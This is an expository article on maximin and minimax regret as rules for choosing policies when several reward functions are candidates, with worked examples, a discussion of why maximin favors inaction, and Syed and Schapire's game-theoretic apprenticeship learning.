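# Minimax regret and maximin utility as rules for choosing under several candidate objectives

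## What do the two rules say, and when are they needed?

Maximin and minimax regret are rules for choosing among options when the value of each depends on something unknown and nobody has probabilities for it that they trust. Maximin picks the option whose worst case is best. An option's regret in a given case is how far it falls short of the best option for that case, and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Statisticians developed both rules in the mid-twentieth century for problems where the unknown was a fact about the world. Computer scientists later applied them to problems where the unknown is the objective itself. A designer has to specify what an automated system should pursue, and any of several specifications could be the right one.

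Such a specification is usually a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation. This function is hard to write down. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people who know which of two outcomes they prefer still find it very hard to say by how much, that the function needs an entry for every state and action, and that people easily confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good it is as a route to a better one. Even a small version of one of their test problems, dividing computing resources among servers as demand shifts, has 900 entries. No convenient formula gives the worth of a particular share of resources to a particular server, so calculating each value takes heavy optimization and simulation.

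A designer can often supply a set of reward functions that contains the right one. Each member is called a candidate objective, and the set is called the candidate set. It may be a short list, or it may be every reward function that satisfies some linear constraints. Regan and Boutilier mention several sources for these constraints. An expert may state bounds at the start, such as a penalty between 50 and 200 for a collision. A person may answer questions, which is called preference elicitation. Answering yes to "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?" rules out every candidate that assigns a lower reward. Or someone may watch the person act. If the person acts optimally, the true reward function must rate that behavior at least as highly as any alternative, which rules out the candidates that don't. None of these methods assigns probabilities to the remaining candidates.

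### Policies and their values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, rewards, and the probability of reaching each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value under a given reward function is the expected sum of the rewards it earns, with each reward discounted by a fixed factor for every step of delay.

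A cleaning robot might work in a hall and a kitchen. At each step, it can clean the room it is in or move to the other one. It starts in the hall, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One policy is to move to the kitchen at once and clean there forever. Under this policy, the robot moves once, with weight 1, and cleans the kitchen at every later step, with weights 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 9. The numbers 1 and 9 are the policy's visitation frequencies, which are the discounted expected number of times it takes each action in each state.

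A policy's value is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the matching reward. If moving has a reward of −1 and cleaning the kitchen has a reward of 2, the policy is worth −1 + 18 = 17. Under another candidate objective, cleaning the kitchen might disturb a sleeping child and have a reward of −1 each time, and the same policy is then worth −1 − 9 = −10. The frequencies stay the same because they depend on the policy and on how the world works, while the candidate objective affects only the rewards. If *f* is the list of a policy's frequencies and *r* the list of rewards, the value is the product *r · f*, which is linear in *f*.

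Linearity also makes it easy to handle a mixed policy, which means drawing one policy at random at the start and then following it. Suppose a coin toss decides between the kitchen policy and one that stays in the hall and cleans there. The hall policy earns a reward of 1 per step under both objectives, so its value is 10 under each. The mixed policy's frequencies and values are the averages of the two policies' frequencies and values, so its value is 13.5 under the first objective and 0 under the second.

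### The rules as formulas

Let *f* range over the frequencies that policies can achieve and *r* over the candidate set. Maximin solves

> max over *f* of [ min over *r* of *r · f* ]

The inner part finds the candidate objective under which a policy does worst, and the outer part picks the policy whose worst value is highest.

Minimax regret takes one more step. The regret of a policy under one reward function is the best achievable value minus the value of that policy, and the rule builds on it in stages:

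> regret of *f* under *r* = [ max over *g* of *r · g* ] − *r · f*
>
> max regret of *f* = max over *r* of the regret of *f* under *r*
>
> minimax regret = min over *f* of the max regret of *f*

Here *g* is the rival policy that would have been best had *r* been known. The same *r* scores both policies, so each comparison is within a single objective. "Minimax regret" refers to both the rule and the resulting number.

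Regan and Boutilier describe minimax regret as a game. The decision maker picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function and rival policy that maximize the gap in expected value between the rival and the chosen policy. If that maximum gap is δ, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ in expected value, whichever candidate reward function is true. Maximin instead guarantees a minimum expected value for the chosen policy.

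Both rules score a policy under each candidate objective by subtracting a benchmark from its value, *r · f*, and then choose the policy whose worst score is highest. They differ only in the benchmark, which is zero for maximin and the optimal value under that objective for minimax regret. Other benchmarks are possible, such as the value that a human expert's behavior would earn.

### Three options, three objectives

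The two rules can lead to different choices in a table with only three options, where each entry is an option's value under one of three candidate objectives.

| Value | r1 | r2 | r3 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plan B | −2 | 6 | −1 | −2 |

Maximin picks Stand by, because both plans can end below zero. The best entries in the three columns are 10, 6 and 0, and for minimax regret we subtract every entry from the best one in its column.

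| Regret | r1 | r2 | r3 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan A | 0 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Plan B | 12 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Plan A has the smallest entry in the last column, so minimax regret picks Plan A. Someone who takes Plan A may well finish at −1 but will never have passed up more than 7, while someone who stands by cannot lose anything but may have passed up 10. These answers assume that a single option is chosen outright, and allowing lotteries among the options can change the result. The regrets also depend on the menu, the set of options available, because it determines the best entry in each column.

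### What a prior would do instead

A designer who had a prior (a probability for each candidate objective) would ordinarily choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the option's values under each candidate, weighted by the candidates' probabilities. Because value is linear in the reward function, this is equivalent to averaging the reward functions and optimizing the average. The uncertainty about the objective then drops out of the calculation, at least for a single choice with no chance to learn more.

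In the table, the prior then determines the choice. Plan A beats standing by when the probability of r1 is above 1 in 11, and Plan B beats Plan A when r2 is more than 12/7 times as probable as r1. With probabilities of 10, 80 and 10 percent, Plan B has an expected value of 4.5 against 0.1 for Plan A, but if r1 is the true objective, Plan B falls 12 short of Plan A. Maximizing expected value does not bound that shortfall. Minimax regret does, which Regan and Boutilier count as an advantage over methods that need a prior. They add that minimax-regret decisions are often easier to compute.

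If every candidate gets the same probability, the choice of plan depends on how the list was drawn up. With three candidates at one third each, Plan A averages about 2.7 and Plan B averages 1. But if the list includes r2 twice, in two nearly identical versions, r2's share rises from a third to a half, and Plan B wins by 2.25 to 1.75. Duplicates don't affect the choice under maximin or minimax regret, but adding or removing a distinct candidate can.

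A drawback of both rules is that they ignore whatever the designer knows about which candidates are likelier. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work is the source of the regret rule, illustrates this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). He imagines an even-money bet of five dollars that internal combustion engines will be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Without probabilities, the two sides of the bet look alike, so a person following minimax regret would toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept it. Savage expected his readers to consider a bet against obsolescence a very sound investment, and he concluded that no categorical defense of the rule was possible.

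Savage did offer a limited argument for minimax regret. Suppose the minimax regret is small compared with what other serious options could lose in states that are not far-fetched. If a friend recommends another option because of long experience or a broker's tip, a person who followed the rule has a good reply. Their choice can lose at most this small amount, and the friend cannot say the same of the alternative. Savage thought the reply might stand even if the person's own rough probabilities favored the alternative, because people's probabilities are often too vague to act on with confidence. By this standard the three-option table is a weak case for minimax regret, since 7 is not small compared with 10 and 12. The argument is strongest when information is easy enough to get that it can greatly reduce the maximum loss.

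### Wald's rule and Savage's

Maximin, the older of the two rules, comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces it from a 1939 paper to a 1950 book in which Wald recast all of statistics as a theory of decisions under uncertainty. Wald pictured the statistician as playing a game against Nature. He thought a statistician who has no idea what Nature's choice is may reasonably act as if Nature meant harm, though he did not believe it did. Wald wrote of making the greatest loss as small as possible, hence "minimax". By loss he meant income with its sign reversed, so his rule is the same as maximin, which makes the smallest income as large as possible.

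Savage reviewed Wald's 1950 book in 1951 and read "loss" differently, as the gap between what an act earns in a given state and the most that any act could have earned there. Savage reported that Wald always stated the rule with negative income, and that in conversation Wald called the other version Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage claimed little credit. The two readings coincide in the problems Wald regarded as typical, where the best achievable income is zero in every state. Some colleagues had proposed the word "regret", but Savage found it emotionally charged and thought it wrongly suggested that people always discover afterwards what they missed. He kept "loss", so "minimax" can refer to either rule in the older literature.

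Savage preferred the second reading, minimax regret, because of an example about a ladder that its owner suspects is defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under maximin the owner throws it away, which may be prudent, but the rule gives the same answer however strongly tests suggest that the ladder is sound. Suppose a free test is wrong one time in twenty, and the owner uses the ladder only if it passes. If the ladder is defective, the expected result is −1.45, which is worse than the certain −1, so maximin ignores the test. Minimax regret favors using the test, because it reduces the maximum regret from 2, for always throwing the ladder away, to 0.45. Savage called the negative-income version, maximin, untenable for statistics, which exists to make use of observations.

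Regan and Boutilier write that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. That fits his later view but somewhat understates his earlier support. In 1954 Savage called it a sometimes practical rule of thumb and, as the reply to the friend shows, argued for it within limits. Giocoli reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". In his 1971 preface to the revised edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics he had grown up with. By then he thought that people should use their personal probabilities. That view does not apply to someone who truly has none, though he would have doubted that there are many such cases.

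### From states of the world to candidate objectives

The MDP version replaces Wald and Savage's states of the world with candidate objectives. The formulas stay the same, with the reward function *r* in place of the state and *r · f* in place of the income, but the columns of the table now represent a different kind of uncertainty. One example in Savage's review is whether to carry an umbrella, where the weather is uncertain but how much the walker minds getting wet is not. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, explains that welfare economics makes the same division. Values determine what counts as social welfare, and the uncertainty is about what each policy would bring about. With candidate objectives, the designer knows how the world responds to each action but is unsure how to value the results.

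In the umbrella problem, every cell comes from a single utility function, so a 6 in the rain column and a 10 in the sun column are amounts of the same thing. In the three-option table, each column has its own reward function, but both rules still compare numbers across columns. Maximin requires judging whether −1 under r2 is worse than 0 under r1. Minimax regret requires less, since it compares only differences, such as whether a shortfall of 7 under r2 is larger than one of 1 under r3. Both rules assume a common scale. Doubling every entry in one column does not change how that objective ranks the options, but it can change which option the rules choose.

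The candidates share a scale if they are all guesses about one person's reward function and that person has answered questions in fixed units. Regan and Boutilier note that a question about a bound can take the form of a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery, so that the person only has to state a preference. Candidates that come from different people, or from rival accounts of what matters, have no built-in common scale. Savage's own version of the rule for groups does not supply one. Its columns stand for the members of a group, but he assumed that they share one utility function and differ only in their probabilities, like a jury whose values the law has fixed and whose members disagree about the facts. A candidate set is closer to a group whose members agree on the facts but have different utility functions.

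## Why does maximin so often recommend doing nothing?

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two options. One is worth 0 in both possible cases, and the other is worth 100 in the first case and −1 in the second. Maximin picks the option worth 0, and would do so even if the 100 were a billion. The cases are environments that an agent might face, but the arithmetic is the same for objectives. If a designer measures gains and losses from the status quo, inaction is worth 0 under every candidate objective, so maximin prefers inaction to any plan that scores below 0 under even one of them.

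Stand by won this way in the three-option table, where the designer had to choose a single option. A mixed policy can sometimes do better, because one plan's gains can offset another's losses. Whether maximin still recommends standing by when mixed policies are allowed depends on the whole candidate set. Below, "collapse" means that no policy, mixed or not, can guarantee more than inaction does.

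### The condition for a collapse

The condition follows from the minimax theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928. Let *r̄* be a weighted average of the candidate objectives, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative. If the designer can use mixed policies, then

> max over *f* of [ min over *r* of *r · f* ] = min over *r̄* of [ max over *f* of *r̄ · f* ]

The left side is the maximin value. To get the right side, we find how much an optimal policy earns under each weighted average and take the lowest of these amounts.

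Half of the theorem is easy to check. Suppose a policy earns at least *v* under every candidate. An average of numbers that are all at least *v* is also at least *v*, so the policy earns at least *v* under every *r̄*, and the optimal policy for *r̄* earns at least as much. So the right side can't be lower than the left. Von Neumann showed that it can't be higher either, given that value is linear in both the frequencies and the rewards and that every mixture of policies is available.

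McMahan, Gordon and Blum apply this to an MDP with costs in place of rewards in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. A robot must cross a hall where an opponent has hidden a sensor at one of four locations, facing one of eight directions. The sensor's placement determines which parts of the hall are costly to cross. In the solution, the worst average gives four placements the weights 0.18, 0.42, 0.11 and 0.28 and leaves a small remainder for the others. Under this average, no route has a lower expected cost than the robot can guarantee by mixing routes.

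Suppose inaction is worth 0 under every candidate. It is then worth 0 under every weighted average of them too, so the right side of the equation is at least 0. It equals 0 only if, under some average, no policy is worth more than 0. So maximin can guarantee no more than inaction does exactly when some weighted average of the candidates makes inaction optimal. That average only has to exist; its weights are not probabilities, and nobody has to find it plausible.

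### How one objective can decide the choice

In the three-option table, including r3 among the candidate objectives is enough to make maximin recommend standing by. Putting all the weight on r3 makes both plans worth −1, so standing by is optimal and maximin can guarantee only 0. Other weightings also make standing by optimal, but they all give r3 a weight of at least 58/77, or about 75 percent. With less weight on r3, at least one of the plans is worth more than 0, so a designer with a prior would stand by only if they were fairly confident in r3.

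Without r3, the table has two columns.

| Value | r1 | r2 | Worst value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand by | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| Plan B | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Plan A with probability 8/19, otherwise Plan B | 58/19 | 58/19 | 58/19 |

A designer who must choose one option outright still stands by. But a designer who takes Plan A with probability *p* and Plan B otherwise expects 12*p* − 2 under r1 and 6 − 7*p* under r2. The first amount rises with *p* and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 8/19. This mixed policy guarantees an expected value of 58/19, about 3.05. Averaging the objectives with a weight of 7/19 on r1 and 12/19 on r2 gives the same value for both plans, and any other weights make the better plan worth more. The guarantee covers only the expected value before the draw, so the result is still −2 if the draw selects Plan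 B and r1 is the true objective.

Maximin can also recommend doing nothing without an objective like r3 that counts against both plans. Suppose there are two candidates and two plans, and each plan gains under one candidate and loses under the other. Some mixture of the plans then beats inaction exactly when the product of the gains is larger than the product of the losses. In the table, these products are 60 and 2. If both losses were 8, the product of the losses would be 64 and maximin would recommend doing nothing. An average with 44 percent on r1 and 56 percent on r2 would then make Plan A worth −0.08 and Plan B worth −0.16, although under each objective alone, one of the plans is clearly worthwhile.

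Maximin's recommendation also depends on where we set zero for each candidate. If we put r3 back and add 5 to all its entries, Stand by is worth 5 under r3 and each plan is worth 4. The ranking and margins under r3 are unchanged, but the mixed policy now earns 4 there and again guarantees 58/19, so mixed maximin recommends acting. Setting the status quo to zero under every candidate is therefore a substantive assumption, and it can produce the collapse by itself.

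### Wide bounds and noisy evidence

Maximin is more likely to recommend inaction when the list of candidate objectives is longer. Adding a candidate can lower a plan's worst-case utility but never raise it, and inaction stays at 0 unless it does harm under the new candidate. Once maximin recommends inaction, only adding such a candidate or removing existing ones can change that.

Maximin is especially likely to recommend doing nothing when the rewards have independent bounds. In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier give each reward a lower and an upper bound, and any combination within the bounds is possible. One candidate then sets every reward to its lower bound. Since visitation frequencies are never negative, this candidate is the worst for every policy, and maximin reduces to finding the best policy for it. Mixing policies cannot help, because no other candidate matters. Suppose the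 cleaning robot earns 0 for standing still, between −0.1 and 2 for cleaning the kitchen, and at worst something slightly negative for everything else. Under maximin it never moves. A designer who widens the bounds to be sure they contain the true rewards makes this more likely.

Evidence that rules out a candidate for certain can end a collapse, but noisy evidence usually can't. Savage's ladder, which maximin throws away whatever the test results, is one case of a general result. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) study a policy maker who has noisy data about a new policy and can adopt it or keep the status quo. Suppose welfare under the status quo is never lower than its worst level among the states where keeping the status quo is the right choice. They prove that ignoring the data and keeping the status quo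 is then optimal under maximin. No rule can beat the status quo in the states where it is right, so no rule can guarantee more than its worst welfare in those states. By assumption, the status quo guarantees that amount in every state.

In the paper's main example, the policy maker has estimates of the policy's effect in other countries and a limit on how much the effect can vary between similar countries. Under maximin, the policy maker still never adopts the policy, however good the results abroad. Good results can arise by chance even if the policy does harm at home, and only the harmful case counts under maximin.

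These examples involve uncertainty about facts, but *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) has one closer to uncertainty about objectives. A planner knows how well off people are under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vote shows who would prefer a new policy but not how strongly. In the worst case, the supporters gain almost nothing and the opponents fall to 0. Suppose everyone is now at 0.5 and 99 out of 100 vote for the change. Average welfare under the new policy could be as high as 0.995 or as low as 0.495. Because 0.495 is less than 0.5, maximin recommends the status quo, and it would do so whenever anyone voted against the change.

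Maximin can respond to data if a rule is judged by a quantile of its performance across samples, such as the median, instead of the average. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) shows that a rule that uses the data can then be the maximin choice, provided its error probabilities are not too large. If Savage's ladder is defective, the median result of following the test is −1, the same as for throwing the ladder away, so following the test ties in the worst case instead of losing. The median improves the result only because it ignores the one time in twenty when the owner uses a defective ladder and loses 10, which someone drawn to maximin out of caution may not want to ignore.

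### When maximin has no preference

A collapse means that no policy can guarantee more than inaction does, but other policies may guarantee just as much. For example, the candidate set may contain both some *r* and its negative because the designer doesn't know whether an effect is good or bad. The two average to zero everywhere, so no policy can guarantee more than 0. Inaction guarantees 0, and so does any policy that is worth exactly 0 under *r* and at least 0 under the other candidates.

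For example, suppose we add two objectives to r1 and r2 from the table. Under the first, Plan A is worth 1 and Plan B is worth −1, and the second is the negative of the first. A fair coin toss between the plans is worth 4 under r1, 2.5 under r2 and 0 under each added objective. Its worst value is 0, the same as for standing by, so maximin is indifferent between them, even though the coin toss is better under r1 and r2 and no worse under the other two.

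Syed and Schapire describe a version of this problem in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, where a program learns from an expert's behavior. They assume the true reward is a weighted average of known features, such as speed, with unknown weights. The learner maximizes the lowest margin by which it could outperform the expert. Because the weights cannot be negative, Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure whether more of a feature is good or bad to include both the feature and its negation. They note that doing this for every feature forces the guaranteed margin to zero, and the learner then mimics the expert. A single pair is enough to bring the margin to zero, since all the weight could fall on that pair, but the learner can still depart from the expert on other features. Doubling every feature removes that freedom.

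Maximin can also end up indifferent when one objective makes every option equally bad. Suppose we add to the three-option table an objective under which all three options are worth −5. Every row now has a worst value of −5, so maximin ranks the options equally. The added objective gives no reason to prefer any option, but the entries that do no longer affect the ranking. If the options were all worth −0.5 under it instead, the worst values would be −0.5, −1 and −2, and Stand by would still come first. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that in their setting, if the new policy and the status quo can both be arbitrarily bad, typically every decision rule is optimal under maximin. Dennis and colleagues describe a related problem in training, where an adversary that tries to minimize an agent's reward can build mazes with no reachable goal. A designer can break such ties by comparing second-worst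 values, but that is an addition to maximin.

### When standing still is right

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes Savage's description of maximin as "ultrapessimistic". *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls it "intentionally ultra-conservative", which is perhaps fairer, because someone would want such a rule in some situations.

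In some cases, maximin isn't even pessimistic. McMahan and colleagues imagine a contest for welding robots with three judges, one who cares most about speed, one about power consumption and one about precision. Each judge can eliminate a robot, so it makes sense for a contestant to maximize the lowest of the three scores, because all three objectives apply at once. In a set of candidate objectives, usually only one is the true one, so the defense of maximin has to rest on what is at stake.

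The best-known defense of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Sunstein (2024) explains in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that Rawls thought maximin plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and could hardly accept some possible outcomes of the options it rejects. Rawls considered it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, most convincing when all three features are strongly present. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to precautionary regulation, illustrates the intuition with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the probabilities, most people would presumably take the second.

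The example with 100 and −1 has neither of the last two features, because the gain is large and the loss is small. Maximin's recommendation depends on neither fact and would be the same if the loss were catastrophic. Rawls's argument therefore supports maximin only after someone has checked the size of the gains and losses and found that the conditions hold.

Gardiner also requires that the worst case be realistic. For a candidate set, this means removing far-fetched objectives before applying the rule, and removing r3 was enough to make mixed maximin recommend acting. The requirement is reasonable, but it brings at least a rough judgment of likelihood back into a method meant for people who have no probabilities. Much of the decision may then depend on which objectives the designer considers far-fetched.

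Another argument for standing still is that some losses are irreversible. If acting could do permanent damage and the chance to act will remain, it may be wise to wait for information. Suppose that standing by for one step would reveal the true objective in the three-option table, and that the delay multiplies later values by 0.9. Waiting and then choosing the best option is worth 9 under r1, 5.4 under r2 and 0 under r3, which is much better than standing by forever. Yet both have a worst value of 0, so maximin is indifferent between them. The prospect of learning more can justify a pause, but maximin does not take it into account. Sunstein adds that delay can itself cause many deaths, as in the coronavirus pandemic, and that the missing information that makes delay attractive also makes its harms hard to calculate.

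### When inaction does harm

Maximin favors inaction only when inaction is comparatively safe. If inaction can do harm, it guarantees only its own lowest value, and the condition for a collapse becomes stricter. Some average of the objectives must make inaction optimal while also giving it that lowest value. Suppose we add to the original table an objective under which standing by is worth −5, because a problem goes untreated, while Plan A is worth 2 and Plan B −1. Standing by now has the lowest worst value. A designer who must choose a single option takes Plan A, whose worst value is −1. If mixing is allowed, the best guarantee is −0.625, from taking Plan A with probability 5/8 and standing by otherwise. Both plans are still worse than standing by under r3, but that is no longer enough to make standing by the maximin choice.

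Doing nothing often carries risks of its own. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that the strong form of the Precautionary Principle, which calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, forbids every course of action, including inaction. Keeping drugs off the market until they are extensively tested protects people from dangerous drugs but withholds useful ones from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Maximin avoids this paralysis because it compares the worst cases and picks the least bad. But the designer must list the harms of inaction as carefully as the harms of acting, and Sunstein suggests that people tend to overlook the benefits they lose by leaving things as they are.

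One of his cases shows maximin favoring intervention. In the worst case, the existing American limit on arsenic in drinking water would allow over 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending on that scale can itself cause deaths by making people poorer, perhaps as many as 30 by the most pessimistic estimate. If we compare only these two worst cases, maximin adopts the stricter limit because 30 deaths are better than 100. But if the limit saves six lives and the spending causes 30 deaths, the decision causes 24 more deaths than it prevents.

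In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) concludes that the rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he describes four conditions under which it is attractive. The first is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. If a regulator knows that this condition holds, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also justify eliminating those cases, so the regulator may not need maximin.

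## How does apprenticeship learning use a worst case and still act?

Maximin tends to recommend inaction when inaction is safe and every plan could do some harm. A learner that has watched an expert can instead fall back on doing what the expert did. Apprenticeship learning is the problem of learning to act from such observations when the reward function is unknown. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng described a program that copies the expert. In 2007 Syed and Schapire recast the problem as a game in which an adversary picks the reward function. Their learner maximizes its worst-case improvement over the expert, and it keeps acting because it can fall back on the expert's behavior.

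### The game

The learner has an accurate model of how the world responds to actions and a list of the *k* features on which the reward depends. Each feature gives every state a score between −1 and 1, and higher is better, other things being equal. The true reward is a weighted average of these scores. The weights are non-negative but unknown, so the candidate set contains every such weighting. A policy's total for a feature is the expected discounted sum of that feature's scores, and the policy's value is the weighted average of these totals.

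The learner picks a mixed policy, and the adversary then picks the weights. If *e* is the list of the expert's visitation frequencies, the learner solves

> max over *f* of [ min over *r* of ( *r · f* − *r · e* ) ]

The game value is the largest margin over the expert that the learner can guarantee. The adversary can put all the weight on one feature, so a policy's guaranteed margin is its smallest improvement over the expert on any feature.

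Suppose there are two features, safety and speed, and two policies besides the expert's.

| Feature total | Safety | Speed | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Careful policy | 9 | 4 | −1 |
| Fast policy | 4 | 9 | −1 |
| Even mix of careful and fast | 6.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The game value here is 1.5. In general it can't be negative, because a learner that copied the expert would have a margin of 0 under every objective. Syed and Schapire need a slightly longer argument, because their learner mixes policies that take one fixed action in each state, while the expert may randomize. By von Neumann's theorem, the game value stays the same if the adversary reveals the weights first. Every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, so the learner can respond with one for those weights and do at least as well as the expert.

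This reversal also shows when the learner can guarantee more than the expert achieves. The game value is zero exactly when the expert is optimal under some weighting. Maximin collapses under the same condition, with inaction in place of the expert's behavior. In the table, the better policy is worth at least 6.5 under any weights and the expert is worth 5, so no weighting makes the expert optimal. The learner can guarantee this improvement only because the designer has specified which direction is good for each feature. As noted earlier, including a feature together with its negation brings the game value to zero.

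### The algorithm

A linear program can solve a game like this, but it would need a column for every policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are about 10<sup>60</sup> deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt the multiplicative-weights algorithm of Yoav Freund and Schapire, which works without writing out the whole table.

1. Estimate the expert's feature totals by averaging over recorded runs, and give every feature the same weight.
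2. Find an optimal policy for the reward function that the current weights define. This is an ordinary MDP with a known reward.
3. Compute that policy's feature totals.
4. Reduce the weight of each feature, by more the better the policy does on it compared with the expert. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for *T* rounds, and return a mixed policy that draws one of the *T* policies with equal probability.

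In step 4, the algorithm multiplies each feature's weight by *β* raised to the power *G*. The base *β* is 1/(1 + √(2 ln *k*/*T*)), which is slightly below 1 when the number of rounds *T* is large. The exponent *G* is the policy's improvement over the expert on that feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In the safety and speed example, both policies are worth 6.5 in the first round. Suppose the algorithm picks the careful one, which beats the expert by 4 on safety and falls 1 short on speed. With 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, the weights move from 50 percent each to about 49.7 percent on safety and 50.3 percent on speed. This small change makes the fast policy optimal in the second round, and the next update brings the weights back to 50 percent each. The algorithm keeps alternating between the two policies, and after 100 rounds it returns the even mix.

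The method works in general because each round's policy is optimal for the current weights, so its margin under them is at least the game value. The updates shift weight toward the features on which the policies have done worst, which keeps the learner's average margin over all the rounds almost as low as any fixed weights would have. The average margin under any fixed weights, including the true ones, is therefore at least the game value minus an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln *k*/*T*).

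Syed and Schapire prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*,

> learner's value ≥ expert's value + game value − *ε*

provided there are enough rounds and enough recorded runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy's value can exceed 10. For an *ε* of 1, and with other errors negligible, about 4,450 rounds are enough for 3 features and about 23,100 for 300 features. For 3 features and 95 percent confidence, about 8,600 recorded runs are enough. These numbers are sufficient, and a particular problem may need far fewer.

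Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeats the same two computationally demanding steps, finding an optimal policy and computing its totals, but it looks for a policy whose totals match the expert's. The learner's value is then neither much higher nor much lower than the expert's, so a bad expert produces a bad learner. The number of rounds in their guarantee grows like *k* ln *k*, while the number in Syed and Schapire's grows like ln *k*. Going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies *k* ln *k* by 300 and ln *k* by only 3. Syed and Schapire claim no such advantage in the number of recorded runs, because they believe their lower requirement also applies to the older algorithm.

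Their guarantee depends on having the right features. If even the closest weighted average of the features differs from the true reward by up to 0.1 per state, then at a discount factor of 0.9 this adds 2 to *ε*, a fifth of the highest possible value. They also sketch a version for a learner that doesn't know how the world responds to actions. The learner treats any action the expert rarely took as leading to a dead end, so it stays close to what it has seen.

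### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a small simulator of a car driving through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car, the off-road feature is 0 when it is on the grass, and each is 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. One expert drives at top speed and doesn't care about collisions. The other drives slowly and tries to hit cars and leave the road.

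| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's learner, fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's learner, bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's learner, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

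The bad expert is the simpler case. The learner can do better than the expert on all three features, so the game value is positive and the theorem explains the result.

The fast expert already has the best possible scores for speed and for staying on the road. An objective that counts only speed makes this expert optimal, so the game value is zero, and copying the expert would also solve the game. The drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions per second therefore goes beyond the guarantee and comes from how the algorithm chooses among solutions. Every feature keeps a positive weight in every round, so each round's policy avoids collisions whenever it can do so without losing speed or leaving the road more often. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, later proved that, under certain technical conditions, the algorithm finds solutions that also exploit an adversary's weak play. This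 helps here because the true objective is not chosen to hurt the learner.

Still, the learner hits another car every two seconds. The run without an expert shows that a slower car can avoid collisions altogether. But the learner must do at least as well as the reckless expert under every candidate objective, including the one that counts only speed, so it drives too fast.

When there is no expert, Syed and Schapire set the expert's totals to zero, which turns the game into plain maximin. The car cannot stop in this simulator, and the resulting policy drives it at medium speed rather than the slowest. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst case, but it is one of several if driving slowly also avoids collisions. The collision and off-road features never score above 1/2, and the slowest speed already scores 1/2, so a slow, safe driver has the same worst value as a medium-speed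 one. The positive weights again break the tie in favor of speed, which they can do because no candidate objective penalizes speed. If the designer had added a candidate that did, maximin would have picked the slowest speed.

The experiment is a small illustration. Its table does not report variation between runs, and the three features came from people who knew what good driving in the simulator looked like.

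### Three benchmarks

The apprenticeship game adds a third benchmark to the two that separate maximin from minimax regret. If *b(r)* is the benchmark under the reward function *r*, all three rules solve

> max over *f* of [ min over *r* of ( *r · f* − *b(r)* ) ]

| Benchmark *b(r)* | Rule | What the learner makes as good as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximin | Its lowest value |
| *r · e* | Apprenticeship game | Its smallest improvement over the expert |
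| max over *g* of *r · g* | Minimax regret | Its largest shortfall from the optimum |

If inaction is worth 0 under every candidate, maximin is the apprenticeship game with an expert who does nothing. A more active expert can change the choice. In the three-option table, where the maximin choice is to stand by, suppose the expert takes Plan A. Plan A is the best option under r1, so the learner cannot guarantee an improvement on the expert, and any other choice would do worse than the expert under r1. The learner therefore takes Plan A, even though it loses 1 under r3, because the expert would lose 1 there too.

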